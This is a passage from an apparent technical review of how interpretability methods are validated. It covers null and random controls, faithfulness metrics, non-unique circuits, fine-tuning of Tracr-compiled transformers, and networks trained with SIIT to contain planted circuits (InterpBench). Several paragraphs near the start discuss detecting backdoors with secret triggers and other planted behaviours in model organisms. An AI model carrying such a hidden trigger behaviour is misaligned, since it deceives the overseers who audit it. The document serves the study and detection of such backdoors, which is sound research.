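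A reported rate may not measure what its name suggests. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports "method-level" false positive rates of 0% for its own method and 40% for a rival, over ten model organisms. The 40% is the four organisms in which the rival found no feature that controlled the planted behaviour. Those are misses, so the figures describe recall, which was 100% for the paper's own method and 60% for the rival. Precision depends on the three features that the paper's own method returned for each organism, and in most organisms only the top-ranked feature controlled the behaviour.

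### Controls with nothing to find

A null control runs the method on a pair of models with no planted change. *Delta-Crosscoder* includes one that compares two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means both models use it equally. Every feature the method could have flagged scored between 0.492 and 0.506.

Comparing identical copies of a model is an easy test, because their activations are identical and the method has no difference to misinterpret. Real fine-tuning changes much more than the behaviour of interest. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that training can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that dictionary methods such as crosscoders cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, a problem that comparing identical copies can't expose.

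Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a stricter control. They trained Qwen3.5-4B models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches the weight changes for words that the model has learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second whenever the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, so it had found a word from the training prompts and not evidence of a backdoor. An apparent detection of refusal words in another backdoor also failed when compared with its control. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier test of diffing methods against controls like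 these.

A method can also be tested on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier could use the activations of a BERT language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive. This control rules out findings that come only from the input text or the architecture. Passing it is weak evidence for a claim about fine-tuning, because the base model already computes a great deal. A second fine-tuned model without the planted behaviour is a closer comparison.

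### Random places and wrong circuits

A random-location control applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen components. If the intervention works as well on those, the method's selection was no better than a random one. The safety neurons and the entity-tracking circuit described earlier both passed such a test.

Passing a comparison with random neurons shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not that the selected ones carry information about the input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. However, giving the selected neurons the values they take on questions about other capitals also barely changed the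 preference. These neurons produce nearly the same signal whatever the question is, and the preference depends on that signal being present.

Comparing a task's circuit with the circuit for a different task is a harder test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison across six tasks and five models. Ablating another task's circuit of attention heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it.

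A random-location control can also be unfair to the random locations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful, and doing the same at random heads worked much less well (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the vectors were computed from the same activations used to choose the heads, which favoured the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of training the output matrices in every layer. Editing a single head was enough for 5 of 24 heads drawn at random.

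Training can put the same behaviour in many different places, so anyone who builds a testbed can choose the place. For the same reason, showing that a location *can* produce a behaviour does not show that fine-tuning put it there.

### Faithfulness and editing as substitutes

When the answer isn't known, researchers usually rely on the faithfulness score described earlier. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

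The original study of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. It measured this by replacing whole heads outside the circuit with their average activations. Because the study had defined the circuit as a set of edges, Miller and colleagues replaced the edges outside it instead, and the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token position. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a much higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The docstring circuit, which completes variable names in Python documentation in a four-layer model, was also sensitive to the method. With edge ablation, it scored far better with average activations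 than with activations from other prompts.

These procedures partly measure different things. Setting a component to zero removes all the information it carries, including information that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next. Swapping in its value from a similar prompt keeps that shared information.

The type of ablation can also change which circuit is correct for a compiled model. One Tracr model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which don't vary between inputs. Zeroing this edge destroys information that the model needs, but replacing its activation with the one from another input has no effect. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under the other type. An earlier comparison of three search algorithms used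 the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one, even though the algorithms searched with activations from other inputs, and all three seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same type of ablation as the search, and made every algorithm work on edges. All three then recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly.

Another common substitute is to edit the place that a method identified and see whether the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the activations of five MLP layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then rewrote the fact with the editing method ROME at each of nine layers. The correlation between the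 probability restored and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoration effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict. The choice of layer may explain so much mainly because the last layer did worse. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers, and four other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact, and the restoration effect never explained more than another 3.2% of the variance. They interpret this as evidence that restoring activations reveals where the model carries a fact during its computation, while editing reveals where one can override it. That seems right,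 though nobody knew where GPT-J stored these facts, so the experiment cannot show whether either method located them.

### More than one right answer

Precision and recall require a single correct list. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether one exists in networks small enough to check every subcircuit. They trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and ran each subcircuit on its own. In one network, 85 subcircuits computed XOR perfectly, and each could be consistently read as a sequence of logic gates in an average of 536 ways. The median number of these explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the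 size experiment had exactly one explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit. The tests may be too weak to tell them apart, or the network may really contain several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own. Weak tests probably account for some of the 85 subcircuits, because XOR has only four basic inputs and running a subcircuit alone ignores its interaction with the rest of the network. Patching the subcircuit and its surroundings separately between two inputs should eliminate some of them, but no test will eliminate a mechanism that really is a duplicate.

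Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a second IOI circuit while penalizing reuse of edges from the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, yet each answers every IOI prompt correctly with all other edges set to zero. They conclude that both are active in normal operation. This is less certain than the perfect scores make it seem, because a search that can choose among about 32,500 edges may assemble a working circuit from parts that the full model uses differently. The second circuit also does not take over when the first is removed from the full model. Accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's edges remain.

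Some non-uniqueness comes from using a pass mark. In a second experiment, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching the neurons could make a model answer with the intermediate step, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar" for a question about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full set changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so any subset with a large enough total effect passed. Scoring each neuron by the size of its effect would still rank them.

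Two descriptions of one mechanism can look like a change caused by fine-tuning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but those edges also helped on tokens of other frequencies. Repeated searches at the same frequency gave different edges too. To check their tests, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected that difference. A search that returns new edges each time for an unchanged model will also do so after fine-tuning, so a claim that training rewired a circuit needs repeated searches on the base model as a null control.

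A model with a planted circuit can still contain another circuit that does the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues object that benchmarks based on Tracr and similar models treat one predefined circuit as the only correct answer. In the example with 100 edges, suppose that 5 of the 10 "false" edges formed a second working circuit. Counting both circuits as correct would raise the list's precision from 33% to 67%. A method that returned only the second circuit would have zero precision and zero recall when scored against the planted circuit, even though the circuit it found did the same job.

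Builders can rule out an independent duplicate of the planted circuit by ablating the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. This test doesn't rule out other circuits that share some of its parts, and treating the planted one as the right answer is a convention. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict or control the model. One working circuit is enough to switch a behaviour on, but removing the behaviour requires disabling every circuit that can produce it.

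Edited sites do not have this problem, because the experimenters know which weights changed. If they let only two layers train, a method that identifies a third layer as the edited site is wrong, even if that layer is a causal site.

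## Fine-tuning a transformer compiled from a program

Training only chosen layers limits where fine-tuning can change a model. Jain and colleagues instead controlled the starting point by fine-tuning a letter-counting model compiled from a program.

### A programming language for transformers

This approach needs a language whose instructions match what a transformer's parts can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each token of the input. Two sequences come built in: `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program builds new sequences from these with the following operations:

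- Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, `indices + 1` turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3.
- `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The result is a grid of true and false values, which corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence, and averages the marked values at each position. An attention head does the same with the tokens it attends to.

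RASP programs can move information between positions only by using `select` and `aggregate` together. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_x = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", it gives:

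| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_x` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler of the same name for RASP programs. The compiler first draws the program as a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each variable can take. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It then assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

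The compiled version of the program above has a residual stream 14 numbers wide. Twelve of them hold the input: the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_x`. The model processes "x a c x" as follows:

1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because the architecture starts with attention.
2. The first MLP reads the direction that stands for the token "x" and writes a 1 into `is_x` at positions 0 and 3.
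3. The second attention layer compares positions. At position 2, the positions 0, 1 and 2 satisfy the condition and get a score of 100, while position 3 gets 0. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the first three positions get a third each and position 3 gets practically nothing. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes 1/3 into `frac_x`.
4. The last MLP does nothing.

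The circuit is exactly known because the compiler put it there. Each active component carries out an identifiable line of the program, and every direction in the residual stream has a label. (Which edges belong to the circuit can still depend on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues showed with this same program.)

### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Compiled models are easy to label because they are so regular, but this regularity also makes them unlike trained models. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, describe compiled weights as very sparse (mostly zeros) and trained weights as dense and unstructured. They trained a network to translate compiled weights back into RASP, and 73% of the programs it produced for new models were functionally equivalent to the originals.

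Tracr also reserves a variable's directions in every layer, even in layers that don't use them. Trained models seem to pack more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions, so the features partly overlap, which is called superposition. A compiled model has no superposition, and its variables line up with individual coordinates, so one can read them directly from the activations.

Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. To help researchers apply this test more widely, *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the largest model has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, since a method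 that works on such simple weights may fail on trained ones. Two other projects start from Tracr programs but end with trained weights. InterpBench trains networks to contain the programs' circuits, and *Tracr-Injection* (2025) distils compiled models into a pretrained language model.

An experiment by Lindner and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning a compiled model could make the compiler's labels inaccurate. They trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, froze all other weights, and penalised any departure from each layer's original output. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled model had used a separate direction for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed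 model seemed to encode the position as a single number. The compiler's labels were no longer exactly right, even though the training included a penalty meant to preserve them, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

### Counting a's, then b's

Jain and colleagues compiled a program that counts the letter "a" in a string. Attention can only average, so Tracr has one head attend to all the a's and to a marker at the start of the sequence. The marker contributes 1 and each "a" contributes 0, so with four a's the average is 1/5, and an MLP converts 1/5 into 4. The full model has three blocks, each with one attention head and an MLP.

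Compiled models are hard to train because their sparse weights cause spikes in the gradient. Jain and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights, which did not hurt performance, and fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count b's instead.

They also planted a shortcut. In some of the training strings, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a constant $q$. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's in a string $x$, a model can get the right answer on these strings with

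$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + q,$$

without ever looking at a "b". Jain and colleagues call the added step $g$ a wrapper. They call the old ability "weakly relevant" to the new task when a wrapper around it works on the fine-tuning data but not in general, and "strongly relevant" when it works in general.

They varied the learning rate and the share of training strings that had the constant difference, and tested each model on strings with and without that difference.

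| Learning rate | Training strings with the constant difference | Accuracy on b's, difference present | Accuracy on b's, difference absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | All | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | None | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | All | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | None | 1.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.001 | All | 94.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.0001 | None | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| 0.0001 | All | 98.3% | 0.2% |

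When every training string had the difference, the model took the shortcut at every learning rate. Without the shortcut, it learned to count b's at the two higher rates and failed at the two lower ones. At a high rate, a few counterexamples were enough to prevent the shortcut. At 0.1, the model counted b's perfectly even when 90% of the training strings had the difference. At 0.01, its accuracy on strings without the difference was 97.0% when 80% of the training strings had the difference and 39.3% when 90% did. At 0.001, its accuracy was already down to 2.3% when half of them did.

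The attention maps fit this pattern. The compiled model attends to the a's, and it still did after fine-tuning at 0.001. After fine-tuning at 0.01 without the shortcut, it attended to the b's as well. With the shortcut in every string, it gave the b's almost no attention. But the maps alone don't show what the model uses, because the model trained at 0.01 without the shortcut still attended to the a's, even though it counted b's almost perfectly and got the number of a's right 0% of the time on strings without the difference.

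Jain and colleagues tested for a wrapper by pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. If $L$ is the loss on the old task of counting a's, removing a weight $w$ changes it by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

They removed the weights with the largest product of weight and gradient, which is a first-order estimate of how much deleting a weight would help the old task. Attribution patching uses the same kind of estimate. Removing a single weight could raise accuracy on counting a's by over 60% in models that had learned the shortcut, but not in models trained without it. The pruned models still gave a range of answers, so they were not just giving one common count every time.

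They also introduced reverse fine-tuning, which trains the fine-tuned model on the old task again and measures how quickly the old ability returns. They report that the compiled ability came back after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, even when the reverse training was at only 0.0001, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1. The detailed results are less consistent. In the runs at 0.0001 with 20% to 60% correlated strings, no recorded accuracy on either task is above 55%, so any recovery there was partial at best.

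A second compiled program shows that whether a learning rate is small enough to preserve a circuit depends on the circuit. Its first block sorts the letters in a string, and its third block reads off the fifth-largest. The new task was to report a letter of a different rank, which requires changing only the reading step. Without a shortcut in the training data, accuracy on the new task was 91.1% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 28.5% at 0.001, 52.6% at 0.01 and 99.3% at 0.1. At the lowest rate, fine-tuning kept the sorting step and changed the reading step. At the two middle rates, it damaged the sorting step without producing a good replacement. At the highest rate, it also damaged the sorting step, but the model still solved the task. The rate of 0.001, which damaged the sorting step here, had left the old circuit in place in the counting model.

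### The same questions in trained models

Jain and colleagues ran similar experiments on a transformer of about 3 million parameters that learned five kinds of task, including counting a's, b's and c's, through ordinary training. Its data came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates strings by repeatedly expanding symbols at random. Its weights are more realistic than compiled weights, but nobody knows the exact circuit it learned before fine-tuning.

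The researchers controlled how relevant the model's existing abilities were by changing how often it practised on b's during pretraining. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using data in which strings with a shortcut had exactly one more "b" than "a". In one comparison, 80% of the fine-tuning strings had the shortcut and the learning rate was 10⁻⁵. When b's had made up 30% of the pretraining requests, the fine-tuned model counted b's perfectly on strings without the shortcut and still counted a's correctly 87.4% of the time. When b's had made up 0.1%, it counted b's correctly 85.7% of the time and a's 6.6% of the time.

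The second model's answers no longer showed the old ability, but other tests suggested that much of it remained inside such models. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate with the shortcut, pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered performance on the new task. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) could usually still recover the number of a's. They did noticeably worse only when b's had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used the higher of the two learning rates tested.

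Reverse fine-tuning gave weaker support for the wrapper hypothesis when b's had been rare in pretraining, which is when the model learns a wrapper. The model then took about 3,000 steps to relearn to count a's, compared with 100 to 1,000 when b's had been common. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's and then a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The old ability did shorten training, but only from 4,500 steps to 3,000, whereas the paper's abstract describes a revival after "only a few gradient steps".

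Another experiment avoids both pruning and retraining. The pretraining data contained three tokens that all meant "count". One could go with any letter, and the other two only ever went with "a". Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model to count b's using the first token. The model then failed to count a's when prompted with that token, but counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining. Since the researchers changed only the prompt, this is good evidence that the ability to count a's was intact, but it doesn't show where in the network fine-tuning had made its change.

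The most realistic test used language models with 91 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them again on stories with twists. As a control, they trained a model that had never seen a story with a twist.

| Model | Twists before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
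|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with prompts that asked for twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two fine-tuned models in the table used the higher of two learning rates. The first model had not really stopped writing twists, so its quick recovery is weak evidence. The second is a fairer comparison because it started at the same 12% as the control. It recovered faster at first, but the control had overtaken it by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages in the original results are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each was measured on only about 16 stories. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence. It dropped within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control. Probes also detected twists almost as well after fine-tuning as before,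 and better than in the control.

### Whether the setup favours a wrapper

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning usually preserves a model's old abilities and makes small changes confined to a few weights or neurons. They support the first claim with several quite different tests, but the second mostly with pruning.

Pruning is an imperfect way to find an edit. It identifies weights that affect the model's behavior, but fine-tuning may not have changed them. Zeroing a weight also removes its original value along with any change. If a weight was 3 before fine-tuning and 4 afterwards, undoing the edit would mean setting it back to 3, not 0. Most weights in a compiled model start near zero, so pruning comes close to undoing the edit. It doesn't in a trained model, where an edit to a neuron that the old ability also needs would be hard to find by pruning.

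A compiled model's zero weights probably do make a local change more likely. Suppose a possible new route through the network multiplies the input $x$ by two weights, $u$ and $v$, that are both zero. The route's output is $vux$, its gradient with respect to $u$ is $vx$, and its gradient with respect to $v$ is $ux$. Both gradients are zero, so training leaves both weights at zero. The noise that Jain and colleagues added makes the gradients slightly nonzero, but at a low learning rate, adjusting a working route is still much easier than creating a new one.

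Tracr's attention heads add to this. With the default scaling, a "b" that the counting head ignores has an attention weight of around 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient that would raise its score is proportional to that weight, so training gets almost no signal that attending to the "b" would help. This may largely explain why attention stayed on the a's at low learning rates, in which case the result reflects the compiler more than it reflects fine-tuning.

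The grammar model had neither of these peculiarities, and pruning a few neurons still restored its old ability, so the compiled weights cannot be the whole explanation. But both experiments involved a shortcut that required only adding a constant, and it is hard to think of a new task that would require a smaller change. The local wrapper also appeared mainly when the shortcut was common and the learning rate was low. Finding one after fine-tuning on a task with no such simple relation to an old ability would be more surprising and more informative.

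### Later evidence

The claim that old abilities persist has held up well, though they do not last indefinitely. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a grammar in which every symbol had several possible expansions, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only some of these (three of six, for example). The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. Their internal representations of those expansions stayed almost unchanged for orders of magnitude more steps, and the models could still interpret the expansions when they appeared in a prompt. Eventually the representations eroded too. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern.

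Suppressing the behaviour took time inversely proportional to the learning rate, while losing the representations took time inversely proportional to its square. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes ten times as long, but losing the representations takes a hundred times as long. This would explain why Jain and colleagues saw the old ability survive best at low rates. It also means a model that looks wrapped after 10,000 steps may no longer look wrapped after a million.

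Later studies of relearning also find that models keep traces of a skill they have lost. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), models of chemical notation that had never learned to close rings needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and lost it. The size of the advantage depended on how thoroughly the skill had been removed. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that knowledge erased from a network can re-emerge even during later training on something unrelated.

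Evidence that the change is local is more mixed. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites Jain and colleagues and the entity-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues as suggesting that fine-tuning mainly makes shallow edits to existing circuits. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on deliberately corrupted name-completion data mainly changed the heads in the original circuit. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in which neurons were active across three model families, though it measured activations rather than weights.

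*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) suggests the opposite. It selected the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. Only 8% to 29% were the same in both versions, though the important neurons remained concentrated in the same late layers. Repeated searches on the base model would be needed as a null control to tell how much of this turnover is due to fine-tuning, which could have caused a large reorganisation.

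If a compiled model is fine-tuned freely, nobody has a list of the correct changes to check the results of patching and diffing methods against. Tracr could supply one by compiling two programs, one that counts a's and another that counts a's and adds $q$, since all the weight differences between the two models would be known. The pair would test the methods, but it wouldn't show whether fine-tuning makes wrappers, because the second model wouldn't be a product of training.

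## Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

We know which circuit a compiled network contains, but its weights are unrealistic. Ordinary training would produce realistic weights, but we would no longer know the circuit. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which makes learning a chosen circuit part of the training objective.

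### Training on swapped activations

The experimenters first write the calculation as a small graph of steps, called the high-level model, and assign each step to one or more components of the network. To test whether a component does its assigned step, they use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching from the network's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base).

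Suppose the high-level model adds three numbers by computing $a+b$ and then adding $c$. On the base input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. On the source input (5, 1, 4), the first step gives 5 + 1 = 6, and putting that value into the base run gives 6 + 3 = 9. If one attention head of a network holds $a+b$, copying that head's activation from the source run to the base run must also produce 9. A network that adds the numbers in another order can get every sum right and still fail this test.

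Training repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a base, a source and one step of the high-level model at random.
2. Make the swap in the high-level model and record its answer.
3. Make the same swap in the network, at the components assigned to that step.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its answer closer to the high-level model's.

The smallest example in the original paper is a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The network already gave the right answers, but after a swap it agreed with the high-level model only 81.25% of the time. One training update raised the agreement to 100%.

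### What the unassigned components do

This procedure swaps only the assigned components, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that the others can then compute part of the answer. Their example is a network that computes $3x+2$ with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit. Suppose node A is the assigned one and outputs $x$, node B doubles A's output, node C always outputs 2, and the network adds all three. The total is $x + 2x + 2$, which is correct. If the experimenters swap A, B recomputes its output from the new value, so the answer still matches the high-level model even though A outputs only $x$ instead of the $3x$ it was supposed to compute.

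Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed, also swaps unassigned components and penalises any change in the answer. In a network that passes, A might output $3x$ and B might output nothing. The table compares the two networks for the base $x=1$ and the source $x=4$.

| Change to the network | Intended answer | Older method: A = x, B = 2A, C = 2 | Strict method: A = 3x, B = 0, C = 2 |
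|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap A | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Swap B | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Swap C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Set C to zero | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Only the swap of B tells the two networks apart. To write the strict method down, let $N$ be the network, $H$ the high-level model, and $N(b; C \leftarrow s)$ the network's output on base $b$ when component $C$ takes its value from source $s$. If $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base, the three losses are

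$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{alignment}} = \text{Loss}\big(H(b; V \leftarrow s),\; N(b; \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{strictness}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b; U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

where $V$ is a step of the high-level model, $\Pi(V)$ is the set of components assigned to it, and $U$ is an unassigned component. The behaviour loss is ordinary training, the alignment loss is the older method, and the strictness loss is the addition.

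The last row of the table shows a gap in the strict method. Node C supplies the 2 in both networks, although nobody assigned it anything. C's output is the same for every input, so swapping it changes nothing and the strictness loss cannot detect C's contribution.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to train the 86 transformers of InterpBench. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a transformer that Tracr compiled from a RASP program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Each compiled MLP corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. Tracr usually needs one or two heads per layer, but the new networks have up to four, so they have spare heads that should not contribute to the calculation.

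The networks are very small. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. These models have 110 to 1,520 edges (median 262), and their circuits have 2 to 66 edges (median 18). Training one InterpBench model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

The 86th model completes sentences in the indirect object identification task. It has six layers, each with four attention heads, and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. Its circuit simplifies the one researchers had proposed for GPT-2 to three steps, each of which occupies a whole layer. The first step detects a repeated name, the second passes on which name to suppress, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a known circuit for the same task so that their benchmark,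 *MIB*, could include one case in which the correct edges are known.

### Checking the planted circuit

For 17 of the models (16 with Tracr programs, plus the name-completion model), Gupta and colleagues swapped one node at a time and counted how often the answer changed. In 11 of the 17, swapping any circuit node changed nearly every answer. Swapping a node outside the circuit changed at most 9% of answers in one model, 4% in another and 1% in the rest. Nodes outside the circuit often had large effects in comparison networks trained without the strictness loss. One label looks wrong even in the strict models. In a network that just copies its input, swapping one of the supposed circuit nodes never changed the answer.

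Replacing a node's activation with its average gave the same separation, but replacing it with zero (zero ablation) did not. In half of the 16 Tracr-based models, at least one node outside the circuit changed some answers when zeroed. The effect was largest in a model that tracks opening and closing brackets, where zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of answers. In a spam detector, zeroing the circuit node changed no answers, while zeroing one outside node changed 10%.

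Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, but they also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The $3x+2$ network suggests that both explanations can be right. Node C contributes the same value to every answer, so whether it counts as part of the circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues found the same dependence in a compiled model.

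A harder test replaces all the nodes outside the circuit at once. With average activations as the replacements, the 14 models that choose among categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy, but the two that output a number fell to 53% and 0%. Gupta and colleagues use a strict threshold, counting a number as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. The model that scored 0% reaches 84% if errors of up to 0.25 are allowed, but an error of 0.25 is large for answers between 0 and 1.

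Replacing many activations at once can push any network into states it doesn't normally enter, which may explain some of the drop. The training may also have contributed, because it swapped only one unassigned component at a time. Two unassigned heads could then learn to compensate for each other, since at least one would always be intact. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders (2024) raised this possibility and instead swapped a random half of the unassigned components at once. Gupta and colleagues used this change for the 69 models they added later.

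In tests by Geng and colleagues, the known circuits in ten of those later models still gave the full model's answer 97.3% to 100% of the time when everything outside the circuit was replaced by activations from other prompts. They had to keep every outgoing edge of each circuit node, because running only the listed edges could leave out contributions that the circuit needs. The resulting circuits have 72 to 587 edges. The need for these extra edges is consistent with how SIIT works, since it swaps whole components and never tests individual edges. The labels for nodes therefore have better support than the labels for edges, although most published scores on InterpBench are for edges.

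Geng and colleagues also tested faithfulness scores on these models by comparing each planted circuit with altered versions of the same size. When they ablated by substituting activations from other prompts, a worse version scored better than the planted circuit in at most 9.3% of comparisons for any of the ten models, and those versions were only slightly worse. When they substituted zeros, the rate was above 70% for two models. In one of these, which swaps neighbouring items in a list, the versions that scored better agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average than the planted circuit did. Someone using zero ablation to check a circuit in that model would usually have rejected the planted one.

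### How realistic the trained networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of one MLP matrix in four networks that all compute the share of tokens so far that are "x". They measured the KL divergence between the weight histogram of an ordinarily trained network and those of the other three. It was 6.87 for the compiled network, but only 0.16 for the SIIT network and 0.12 for the network trained without the strictness loss.

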